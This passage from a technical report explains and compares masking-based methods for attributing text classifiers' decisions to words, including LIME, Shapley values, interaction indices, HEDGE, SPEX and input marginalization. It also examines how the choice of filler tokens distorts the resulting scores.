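The results for necessity are less consistent. Balkır and colleagues expected a classifier with low necessity for the group word to flag abuse of other targets too, and the classifiers with the lowest and highest scores fit that pattern. The classifier trained on Founta's abuse labels had the lowest necessity scores, and it flagged 72 percent of insults to individuals and 37 percent of insults to objects. The one trained on Vidgen's hate labels had the highest scores, and it flagged no insults of either kind. But the two classifiers in between, trained on Davidson's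 and Vidgen's abuse labels, had nearly identical necessity scores, and one flagged 28 percent of insults to individuals while the other flagged 61 percent. Flagging an insult to an individual is also arguably correct for a classifier trained to detect abuse.

Methods that give each word a single score could not distinguish these cases. SHAP, the family that includes KernelSHAP, gave "Muslims" an average score of 0.39 in the classifier trained on Founta's abuse labels and 0.37 in the one trained on Davidson's. But the Founta classifier wrongly flagged 78 percent of the harmless sentences about Muslims, compared with 22 percent for the Davidson classifier. The word's sufficiency scores, 0.82 and 0.41, reflect that difference.

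## How can masking show that words act together?

Leave-one-out gives low scores to words that can stand in for each other, like the signs of a stroke in the hospital note. Suppose a film review contains "awful" and "terrible", and a classifier labels it negative with a confidence of 0.95. Masking either word alone leaves the confidence at 0.95, so both words score zero, but masking both lowers it to 0.10.

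Leave-one-out can also go wrong when the two words have different functions. For example, a review's verdict might be "not bad". Let $v(S)$ be the log-odds of "positive" when the classifier is given only the words in the set $S$, with filler replacing the others. The values here are invented.

| Words left in | neither | "not" | "bad" | "not bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "positive" | 0 | −0.2 | −2 | +1 |

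Removing "bad" from "not bad" lowers the log-odds from 1 to −0.2, so leave-one-out gives "bad" a score of +1.2, as if it were a word of praise. "Not" gets +3. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes the opposite case. In a negative review with the phrase "not interesting", removing "interesting" makes the output less negative, so the word looks like criticism. These scores correctly measure the effect of removing each word, but they don't show that "not" reversed the meaning of the word after it.

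Showing that words act together requires masking them in combination. LIME and Shapley values, the two best-known methods that do this, then reduce the results to one number per word.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximate the classifier near one text with a simple weighted sum. Their method, LIME, works as follows:

1. Make several thousand copies of the text, each with a random selection of its words removed.
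2. Run the classifier on every copy and record its confidence.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as it gets further from the original text.
4. Pick a limited number of words and find the score for each that makes the sum of scores match the recorded confidences best.

Write $z_i = 1$ if a copy $z$ still contains word $i$ and $z_i = 0$ if it doesn't. LIME chooses the scores $w_i$ to minimise

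$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight shrinks.

With 5,000 copies, an explanation of a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. The stroke note's model took 0.13 seconds per run, so 5,000 copies would take about 11 minutes.

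One classifier examined with LIME sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and labeled 94 percent of new posts correctly. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were labeled "atheism". Scores for individual words were enough to expose this problem because each word was suspicious by itself.

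A weighted sum can't fit all four versions of the "not bad" review. If they count equally, the best sum is $-0.8$, plus 1.4 if "not" is present, minus 0.4 if "bad" is present. It misses the true log-odds by 0.8 on every version, and predicts 0.2 for "not bad" instead of 1. If the blank version has almost no weight because it is so far from the original, the sum can match the other three exactly, and the scores for "not" and "bad" become 3 and 1.2, the same as with leave-one-out. So "bad" can count as criticism or praise depending on $\sigma$. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice of weights also significantly affected how a joint effect was split between features in decision trees.

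Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a faithful explanation of this kind may not exist if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text. They suggest measuring how well the sum matches the classifier on the masked copies and showing the user the result. The result would be a useful warning for "not bad".

### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Applying it to a text means replacing every word with filler, then restoring the words one at a time. Each word gets credit for the change in the model's output when it is restored. That credit depends on which words were restored earlier, so a word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

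"Not bad" has two orders. If "not" comes first, it gets −0.2 and "bad" then gets +1.2. If "bad" comes first, it gets −2 and "not" then gets +3. The averages are 1.4 for "not" and −0.4 for "bad", which add up to the log-odds of the full phrase. For a text with $n$ words, collected in the set $N$, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

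The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ arrive before word $i$.

With "awful" and "terrible", whichever word is added first raises the confidence by 0.85, and the other adds nothing. Each word gets the average, 0.425, which is much more informative than zero. But the credit per word shrinks as more such words appear. If a review contained ten interchangeable insults, each would get 0.085 and rank below an unrelated word that always adds 0.10.

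Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the best-known argument for using these values, which they called SHAP values. They consider explanations made of a base value plus one score per feature, and impose three conditions. The base value and the scores must add up to the model's output. A feature that is missing from the input must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. They prove that only Shapley values meet all three conditions. But the proof assumes that the explanation is a sum, so it gives no reason to think that a sum describes a particular classifier well.

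An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^n$ subsets of the words, which is hopeless for the 44-word stroke note. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted sum to masked copies as LIME does, but gives a copy with the words $S$ the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the blank text and the full text, which forces the sum to match both exactly. Among the other copies, the weight is highest for those that keep nearly all the words or hardly any. Fitting all subsets would give the exact Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a random sample of subsets, and *FastSHAP* (2021) reports that this sample often has to be large for accurate results.

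### Measuring the interaction

The interaction between two words is the part of their joint effect that is left after subtracting their separate effects:

$$I(i,j) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

For "not bad" it is $1 + 0.2 + 2 + 0 = 3.2$. For "awful" and "terrible", using the confidence in "negative", it is $0.95 - 0.95 - 0.95 + 0.10 = -0.85$.

An interaction is positive when the output with both words is higher than their separate effects would predict, and negative when it is lower. If both words raise the output separately, a negative interaction indicates redundancy, because the second word repeats evidence from the first, and a positive one indicates synergy. If both words lower the output, the signs mean the opposite. *Faith-Shap* (2022) gives an example from a film review, where the output is the probability that the review is positive. "Headache" scored −0.205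 and "instead" scored −0.321, while their interaction was +0.252. Together they lower the score by 0.274 instead of 0.526, so they are partly redundant. In "not bad", the interaction is large enough that the two words together raise the score, although each lowers it separately.

Shapley values include the interaction between words, but it can't be recovered from the values alone. With two words, each gets its separate effect plus half the interaction, so "bad" gets $-2 + 1.6 = -0.4$. A second classifier that always adds 1.4 for "not" and subtracts 0.4 for "bad", whatever the other words are, would have the same Shapley values and the same output for this phrase. But its interaction would be 0 instead of 3.2. It would count "not" as positive in any text and score "bad" alone at −0.4, where the first classifier gives −2.

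A high Shapley value also doesn't show that a word is needed. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) illustrates this with a chain of three quantities, in which each influences the next and only the last directly affects the outcome. Anyone who knows the last quantity can ignore the other two, yet the three Shapley values are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83. Zheng and Raskutti replace the average over orders with the minimum, so a feature scores zero if it adds nothing to at least one set of other features.

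For "awful", the minimum of 0.85 and 0 is 0, and the minimum for "terrible" is also 0. Each word is redundant while the other is present, but deleting both because both scored 0 would change the decision. The method also requires what Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity, meaning that a feature that adds nothing to one set adds nothing to any larger set. They prove that this holds for a broad class of statistical models, but negation can easily violate it. If "not" by itself had an effect of 0 instead of −0.2, its minimum would be 0 and it would count as redundant, even though removing it from "not bad" reverses the label.

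### Longer texts and competing definitions

With more than two words, the interaction between a pair depends on which other words are present. For example, the text might contain a third insult, "dreadful", that is also enough by itself for a confidence of 0.95. With "dreadful" masked, "awful" and "terrible" still have an interaction of −0.85. With "dreadful" present, masking either or both of the others changes nothing, so their interaction is 0. Masking words two at a time in the full text would therefore miss the redundancy, just as leave-one-out misses it with two words.

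The usual solution is to average the interaction over different selections of the other words, which can be done in several ways. The Shapley interaction index uses weights similar to those in the Shapley value. The Faith-Shap index uses the sum of single-word and group effects that best fits the model's outputs. For the pair "headache" and "instead", the Shapley interaction index gave 0.333 and the Shapley-Taylor index gave 0.268, both fairly close to Faith-Shap's 0.252. The rankings differ more below the strongest interactions. Shapley-Taylor's second-strongest pair, "view" and "instead", is not among Faith-Shap's 14 strongest entries.

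*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) searched 100 texts in a sentiment task for word pairs with large interactions. Some pairs involved negation, as expected. Another pair was "A" and "crisp", the opening words of a review. "A" has almost no effect on its own, and the paper attributes the interaction to "crisp" counting for more at the start of a review. A large interaction can therefore reflect word position rather than a grammatical link between the two words.

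### Phrases

A 44-word text contains 946 pairs of words, 13,244 triples and 135,751 groups of four. One way to shorten the search is to look only at phrases, on the assumption that words mostly interact with their neighbours.

Jin and colleagues score each phrase with Sampling and Occlusion (SOC). To isolate the phrase from its surroundings, SOC replaces the ten neighbouring words with alternatives from a small language model, then measures how much the classifier's output changes when padding replaces the phrase. It averages this change over 20 samples, which takes 40 model runs per phrase. The interaction is the phrase's score minus the sum of the scores of its parts.

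They tested SOC on BERT, a pretrained language model like RoBERTa, which they had trained further on sentences from film reviews. SOC's word scores correlated at 0.63 with the coefficients of a simple linear classifier, compared with 0.22 for plain occlusion. Its phrase scores correlated at 0.66 with people's sentiment ratings of the same phrases, compared with 0.41 for plain occlusion. For an LSTM the gains were smaller, from 0.65 to 0.72 for words and from 0.49 to 0.56 for phrases. These are mostly tests of plausibility, because agreement with a linear classifier or human raters doesn't show how BERT combined the words. SOC also measures a phrase's effect across many possible contexts, which may differ from its effect in the review being explained.

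*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) presents HEDGE, a method that repeatedly cuts a text in two. For every possible cut, HEDGE measures the interaction between the parts on either side, averaged over versions of the text in which neighbouring parts are present or replaced by padding. It cuts where the interaction is lowest and repeats until only single words remain, so words that depend on each other should stay together longest. However, the published formula takes the lowest signed value, so it would split a redundant pair such as "awful terrible" early.

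BERT correctly labelled one review positive, and HEDGE's explanation kept "not a bad" together as a phrase. An LSTM labelled the same review negative, and HEDGE's explanation showed that "bad" counted towards that label, with no such link to "not". The same contrast appeared with "never fails" in another review. Single-word scores can leave out this difference, which is a reasonable explanation of why BERT was right and the LSTM was wrong.

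The numerical tests are less clear. Chen and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring 20 percent of words and measured how much BERT's confidence fell.

| Method | Fall on short film-review sentences | Fall on full-length reviews |
|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.479 | 0.411 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.464 | 0.335 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.411 | 0.223 |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.060 |

HEDGE came first, but leave-one-out did better with fewer deletions. The test also ranks single words, which HEDGE scores by running the classifier on each word surrounded by padding, so the comparison barely tests interactions between words. In a more relevant test, Chen and colleagues moved the words of the top-scoring phrase to random positions in the text. On the short sentences, BERT's confidence fell by 0.124, compared with 0.020 for the LSTM. This is consistent with BERT relying more on how words combine, but BERT might also just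 react badly to scrambled sentences. Chen and colleagues could have checked this by scrambling unimportant phrases as well.

HEDGE and SOC both miss pairs of words that are not neighbours, such as a "not" at the start of a sentence and an adjective ten words later. *PE* (2024) criticizes HEDGE for this and notes that a later method can join such words but is slow.

Archipelago, which *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) introduced, can handle separated words. It measures the interaction of every pair and merges pairs that share a word. If "not" interacts with "bad" and "bad" with "acting", all three form one group. This keeps the number of model runs roughly proportional to the number of pairs, about a thousand for the stroke note if each pair is tested against one background. Archipelago then scores a group $G$ by its effect when everything else is blank:

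$$\phi(G) = v(G) - v(\varnothing).$$

"Not bad" gets a score of +1, not its interaction of 3.2. The paper argues that the interaction is good for detecting that words belong together but confusing as a measure of what they contribute. This seems right, because someone who reads "3.2" next to "not bad" would think the phrase is very strong praise. One weakness of the merging is that it relies on pairs to reveal larger groups. If three words matter only when all three are present, no pair shows any interaction against a blank background.

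### SPEX

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for interactions among hundreds of words, however far apart they are. The method assumes that only a few of the possible interactions matter. In one of the paper's examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods give "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX reports them as a pair.

The method relies on a fact about functions of this kind. Whatever the classifier does with the masked versions of a text, its output equals a sum with one term for each group of words $T$:

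$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T).$$

The coefficient $F(T)$ is added if an even number of the group's words are present and subtracted if the number is odd. For "not bad", the coefficients are −0.3 for the empty group, −0.7 for "not", 0.2 for "bad" and 0.8 for the pair. In any two-word text, the pair's coefficient is a quarter of the interaction.

A text of 500 words has $2^{500}$ coefficients, but if nearly all are close to zero, SPEX can find the large ones without checking each group. It proceeds in three steps:

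1. It chooses sets of maskings for which the coefficients fall into a few hundred bins, and the measurements reveal only the total in each bin. Since few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them.
2. It repeats the measurements with certain words switched between masked and unmasked. Each switch flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which words are in its group. The pattern of signs therefore identifies the group. An error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to send messages over noisy lines, makes this work even if the small coefficients distort some signs.
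3. It subtracts the terms it has found, which may leave a single large coefficient in other bins, and continues until it finds no more.

Kang and colleagues set the code to handle groups of up to about five words. They tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, 20 in each of eight length ranges, with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They judged each explanation by how well it predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random maskings of the same review. They measured this with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For comparison, on the four versions of "not bad", the best sum of single-word scores has an $R^2$ of 0.45, and adding the interaction raises it to 1.

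| Words in the review | Model runs for SPEX | $R^2$, SPEX | $R^2$, all single words and pairs | $R^2$, LIME | $R^2$, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 16,128–21,504 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 21,504–27,648 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| 128–255 | 31,488–35,328 | 0.82 | not feasible | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 512–1,013 | 39,168–43,008 | 0.73 | not feasible | 0.61 | −4.78 |
| 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 0.71 | not feasible | 0.59 | −17.31 |

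The perfect score for the shortest reviews means little, because SPEX makes more runs than there are ways to mask a text of up to 14 words. On reviews of more than a thousand words, a plain sum of word scores gives a rough picture of the model, scoring 0.59, and interactions improve it moderately, to 0.71. Interactions matter more when a model has to combine facts. When a language model answered questions from 8 to 15 sentences of Wikipedia, LIME's $R^2$ was 0.38 and SPEX's was 0.87, although the gap was much smaller for 64 to 127 sentences (0.53 against 0.63).

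SHAP's very poor figures are partly due to the choice of test. Random masking hides about half of the words, whereas SHAP scores only have to add up correctly for the full text and the blank one. SPEX's good figures apply only to reviews with about half the words missing.

For the Wikipedia questions, human annotators had marked the sentences needed for each answer. SPEX's top groups matched these sentences more closely than the top groups from two other interaction methods did, and in one case with 128 sentences, its top group of three was exactly the marked set. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations list the sentences without showing how they combine, so they can't confirm the interactions. It also notes that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets.

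SPEX can also help diagnose a mistake. Kang and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem in which the trolley heads away from the five people on the track. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1 percent of the time when asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. SHAP rated the two occurrences of "trolley" as the most harmful words. SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Those words are typical of the original puzzle, so the model may have been answering that puzzle instead of the altered one.

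### ProxySPEX

For the stroke note, SPEX would need 27,648 runs, or about an hour at 0.13 seconds each. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by making a second assumption, that large groups rarely matter unless their smaller parts do too. If "never", "fails" and "impress" interact as a trio, at least some of the pairs and single words should also have sizeable coefficients. In small samples of film reviews and captioned images, they removed one word at a time from the groups with the largest coefficients, and more than 80 percent of the resulting smaller groups were also among the largest.

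ProxySPEX masks words at random, runs the model on the masked texts, and trains gradient-boosted trees on the results as a stand-in for the model. These are small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. A tree splits on one word and then on another within each branch, so it is well suited to groups of words that build up step by step. The trees' coefficients are easy to compute without running the original model again, and about 200 coefficients were enough to keep the accuracy.

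The experiments used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ runs, which would be about 480 to 1,920 for the stroke note. On 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. It was only about three times faster, because DistilBERT is fast and training the trees also takes time. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's explanations were roughly 15 to 25 percent more accurate than a sum of single-word scores fitted to the same maskings.

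The trees can miss a group whose parts have no effect of their own, because no single split reduces the error. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial function made only of ten groups of five features, on which the trees did badly. They haven't shown how often classifiers contain such groups. The 80 percent figure comes from inputs that SPEX could already explain well, so it may not hold for inputs that are harder to explain. A list of 200 interactions is also hard to read, and both papers acknowledge that people need better ways to display the results.

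### The output scale and the filler

Two words can interact on one output scale but not on another. In the earlier example, "superb" and "moving" each add 2 to the log-odds of "positive", whatever else is in the review, so their interaction on the log-odds scale is zero. If the rest of the review is neutral, the probabilities of "positive" are 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, which gives an interaction of −0.28. The words look redundant because the probability can't rise above 1. If the rest of the review is very negative, with log-odds of −4, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, and the words look synergistic, with an interaction of +0.28.

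Log-odds are usually better for testing whether a classifier does more than add up the evidence from each word, because a model that only adds evidence has no interactions on that scale. Probabilities are better for testing whether a second word would have changed the result. HEDGE works with probabilities, while SPEX used the raw score for "positive" before its conversion to a probability, so the interactions they report aren't directly comparable.

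The choice of filler also affects the result, because three of the four terms in the interaction formula come from texts with something missing. In the "not bad" example, "not" by itself scored −0.2. If a different filler made the classifier treat "not" plus a gap as a complaint and score it −1.2, the interaction would rise from 3.2 to 4.2, and the Shapley value of "bad" would rise from −0.4 to +0.1. The word's contribution would change from negative to slightly positive, although the classifier and the review stayed the same.

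## What should take the place of a removed word?

To remove a word from a text, an investigator has to give the classifier some other input. The usual choices have very different effects inside a transformer, the type of network behind BERT, RoBERTa and most current language models. A transformer starts with a list of numbers for each token, which combines the token's embedding with information about its position. In every layer, each position then takes in information from other positions, weighted by attention weights that add up to 1. An attention mask, a row of ones and zeros with one entry per token, marks which positions get no weight with a zero.

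### What each rule changes

Deleting a word also removes its position, so every later word moves forward and the words on either side become neighbours. The other rules preserve the position. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing bias in language models, replaces a three-token phrase with three copies of a placeholder so that later tokens keep their positions.

A placeholder such as the mask token still has an embedding that other positions take in. A zero vector removes the word's embedding but leaves its position, so the model still receives some input there. The effect of a padding token depends on the attention mask. If the attention mask has a zero at that position, the other positions take in nothing from the token, which has the same effect as blocking attention to the original word. If it has a one, the model reads the padding token as if it were a word. A language model can also suggest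 another word for the gap.

| Replacement rule | What other positions take in | Later words | Did this occur in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Move forward | Short texts did, broken sentences rarely |
| Mask token | The mask token's embedding | Stay | In BERT's and RoBERTa's first training, but usually not while they learned to classify |
| Padding token, ignored | Nothing | Stay | At the ends of texts, rarely in the middle |
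| Padding token, read as input | The padding token's embedding | Stay | Normally not |
| Blocked attention | Nothing | Stay | As for ignored padding |
| Zero vector | Position information without a word | Stay | Normally not |
| Word from a language model | The new word | Stay if it has as many tokens | Yes, if the result is ordinary text |

(Some software skips padding when it numbers the positions, in which case later words move after all.)

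Masking can also happen too late to remove a word, because after the first layers neighbouring positions have already taken in information about it. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compared late masking with deletion in a model that judges sentiment from words, sound and video. For the most influential word of each utterance, the two methods agreed moderately on the intensity of the sentiment and only weakly on the probability of the label. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because deletion shifted the later words.

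### The mask token in training

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in prompts to large language models with a mask token, which it describes as a way to avoid out-of-distribution effects. It is doubtful that masking avoids these effects even for BERT, which has a mask token. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) left the mask token out of its comparison because the token never appears when a BERT classifier is trained on its task.

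Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a BERT model that learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, so every explanation compares the model's confidence for the word with the same number, its output for that token. This number depends largely on the model's random starting values and training settings, since nothing in the dictionary determines it. If "pleasant" has a confidence of 0.9, it scores 0 when the lone mask token also gets 0.9, but 0.7 when the token gets 0.2.

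Placeholders can also push a model towards a particular label. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a brain scan that an image classifier correctly labelled "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure this bias by comparing how often the model chooses each label on intact inputs and on inputs with random parts replaced. For text, they tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions with some words replaced by "UNKWORDS".

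Changing the replacement rule did not consistently reduce the bias, so Sridhar and colleagues kept the rule and corrected the output. They replaced the list of raw label scores, $z$, with $Wz + b$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output on a damaged input matches the label the model gave to the intact one, preferably with a separate correction for each share of the input removed. This often reduced the bias more than retraining the model did. But it mainly corrects a general tilt towards some labels. It doesn't show that the answer to any particular damaged question is meaningful, since a medical question with half its words missing, for example, may no longer have a clear answer.

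### When the model reads the padding

A widely used software library treats padding as real input if a programmer forgets to supply the attention mask. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, deliberately reproduced this mistake by putting between 1 and 128 padding tokens in front of prompts to ten Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and marking the padding as valid input. Activations shifted most in the two Llama 2 models and the two smallest Qwen models. Answer quality fell sharply from four padding tokens onwards in both Llama 2 models and the older of those two Qwen models. The smaller Llama 2 model gave a sensible answer to "Are you a human?" with up to four padding tokens, an empty answer with eight, and gibberish with 16 or more. The Gemma models still wrote good answers.

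One of the tests resembles classification. Llama 3.1 was given a short text about a grandfather and a grandson booking a taxi by phone, and had to choose which of them was uncomfortable with phones or answer that the text didn't settle it. Without padding, the model chose the grandfather. With one or two padding tokens it answered that the text didn't settle it, with four or eight it chose the grandfather again, and with 16 it chose the grandson. An investigator who replaced words with readable padding and saw changes like these could easily attribute them to the missing words. But Himelstein and colleagues added padding only in front of the text, so padding in the middle could have a larger or smaller effect.

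Filler can also affect the last step of a classifier. Some classifiers calculate the label from one special token, while others average over all positions. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) studied an averaging classifier that sorts DNA sequences by the organism they come from. They masked tokens by shrinking their embeddings to zero. When they masked the entire input, the classifier did not give all labels equal probabilities. The masked positions still produced outputs in the later layers, and the average included them. Masking these outputs as well, just before the averaging, fixed the problem.

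Suppose a classifier averages one score per word to get the log-odds of "positive". A ten-word review contains "great", which scores 4, and nine words that score 0. The average is 0.4, which gives a confidence of 0.60. If filler with a score of −1 replaces the nine neutral words, the average falls to −0.5 and the confidence to 0.38. "Great" then seems insufficient for a positive label, but only because of the filler. If the classifier instead leaves the filler out of the average, the average rises to 4 and the confidence to 0.98.

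Unequal probabilities are sometimes the right output for a blank text. If 80 percent of the training reviews were positive, a confidence of 0.80 in "positive" would be a reasonable guess about a review with no words. An investigator who pads a text step by step still needs to know where the confidence will end up, and can find out by running the classifier once on the fully padded text.

### Measuring the disturbance

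Hase and colleagues tested how much five replacement rules disturb a classifier. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks: labelling film-review sentences as positive or negative, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each combination of model and task, they trained ten models with different random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the training examples. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and measured the accuracy. If two rules remove equally many tokens and one leaves the accuracy lower, its replacements are probably further from the training data.

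Blocked attention and the mask token performed best. The better of the two beat the next-best rule by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 points for RoBERTa on sentence pairs, and by up to 2.4 and 4.7 points, respectively, on film reviews. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa on film reviews, and zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT. The fifth rule, marginalization, averages the classifier's output over words that a language model suggests for the gaps. It was regularly more than ten points worse than the best rule.

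The comparison put marginalization at a disadvantage. According to the supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods*, the other four rules each got ten random removals per text and a majority vote, while marginalization got one removal because it is slow. Accuracy is also a poor measure for this rule. If a language model fills "a ___ film" with "terrible", the classifier should answer "negative", even if the original review was positive. This counts as an error, although the classifier labeled an ordinary phrase correctly. The ranking of the other four rules is more convincing, but it applies to models with standard training. The differences almost disappeared when Hase and colleagues also trained the models on masked texts.

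For text, there is usually no correct output to check a replacement rule against. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, had one because they studied Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that accepts questions with or without an image. For 100 questions about pictures, they removed the whole image under six rules and measured the KL divergence between the model's answer probabilities and its probabilities for the question alone. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical.

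| How the image was removed | Distance from the answer without an image |
|---|---|
| Blocked attention | 0.37 |
| Average embedding | 1.38 |
| Padding token's embedding, read as input | 1.45 |
| Black image | 2.72 |
| Blurred image | 3.14 |
| Grey image | 3.27 |

Blocked attention came closest, which agrees with the result for BERT and RoBERTa. This test treats leaving the image out as the correct form of removal. That makes sense for a picture, since the question alone is an ordinary prompt, but leaving a word out of a sentence often breaks it. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also scored each question by how strongly the text, rather than the picture, determined the answer. The average score ranged from −0.33 to −0.61 depending on the rule, but the order of the questions hardly changed (rank correlations with blocked attention were at least 0.947). If this holds for text, a poor choice of filler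 may change the size of the scores without changing the ranking of examples much.

### Input marginalization

Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid damaged text altogether, so they asked how the classifier's output would change if a different word stood in the same place. Their method, input marginalization, uses BERT to estimate the probability $p(w \mid x_{-i})$ that each word $w$ in its vocabulary would fill the gap, then averages the classifier's confidence over these words:

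$$\bar f_i = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\; f(y \mid x \text{ with } w \text{ in position } i).$$

The word's score is the log-odds of the original confidence minus the log-odds of this average. Harbecke and Alt proposed a similar method in the same year.

In one example, a classifier is 0.979 confident that "It's also, clearly, great fun" is positive. The comma before "great" has nothing to do with sentiment, but replacing it with a padding token that the model reads lowers the confidence. Input marginalization instead averages the confidence over possible replacements, weighted by how likely BERT considers each one. Replacing the comma with "a" gives 0.977 and replacing it with "not" gives 0.457, but BERT considers "not" very unlikely there, so the average is 0.978 and the comma is assigned almost no importance.

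BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, and testing them all for every word would take far too long. Kim and colleagues skipped substitutes with a probability below 0.00001, which left an average of 791 per word and barely changed the scores. The 44-word stroke note would still need about 35,000 model runs, or 75 minutes at 0.13 seconds each. A cut-off of 0.001 leaves only 33 substitutes per word, which would take about three minutes, and the scores had a correlation of 0.993 with those from the full calculation.

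To test the method, Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring words one by one with BERT's suggestions until they had replaced 20 percent of the text. They plotted the classifier's confidence and measured the area under the curve, which should be small if the scores identify the words that matter. The area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.528 for readable padding and 0.517 for an unknown-word symbol. Words that human annotators had marked as neutral got an average score of 0.053 from input marginalization and 0.175 from padding, but this is evidence only of plausibility.

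The scores also depend on the language model that fills the gaps. After Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one sentence fell from 0.256 to 0.007, although the classifier and the sentence had not changed. Presumably, after this training, BERT assigned a higher probability to "film" as the missing word.

### The case against input marginalization

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, reproduced the main result and then showed that it depended on the test. Kim and colleagues had used BERT's suggestions both to score the words and to check the scores. When Pham and colleagues deleted the top-scoring words instead, input marginalization lost to leave-one-out with deletion:

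| Area under the curve (lower is better) | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out with deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, top words replaced by BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Film reviews, top words deleted | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Sentence pairs, top words replaced by BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| Sentence pairs, top words deleted | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each method scores best when the test removes words the same way the method does. This affects any comparison that checks explanations by removing words, including several in earlier sections of this report.

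Pham and colleagues therefore added tests that avoid this bias. In one, they removed the top-scoring 10 percent of words from every film review and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy fell from 92.6 percent to 74.6 percent when leave-one-out chose the words, to 76.2 percent when input marginalization chose them, and to 89.2 percent when they were chosen at random. Leave-one-out was slightly better at this level, but there was no clear difference between the two methods with 20 or 30 percent of the words removed. In another test, they gave the classifier's last layer random weights, which should change the scores a lot. The scores changed sign for 71 percent of the words with leave-one-out and 62 percent with input marginalization.

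They explain this insensitivity with the phrase "hot air balloons". When "hot" is missing, BERT fills the gap with "hot" again with a probability of 0.9997. Write $p$ for this probability, $f(x)$ for the original confidence and $\bar f_{\text{other}}$ for the average confidence with other words in the gap. The fall in confidence is then

$$f(x) - \bar f_i = (1-p)\,\big(f(x) - \bar f_{\text{other}}\big) \le 1 - p.$$

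For "hot", confidence can fall by at most 0.0003, however the classifier uses the word. Highly predictable words are common. BERT's top guess was the original word 49 to 65 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. In those cases the word's average probability was at least 0.81, which leaves an average fall in confidence of at most 0.19. Input marginalization uses log-odds, and a fall from 0.999 to 0.809 is large on that scale. For words as predictable as "hot", though, the score is close to zero whether it is measured in probability or log-odds.

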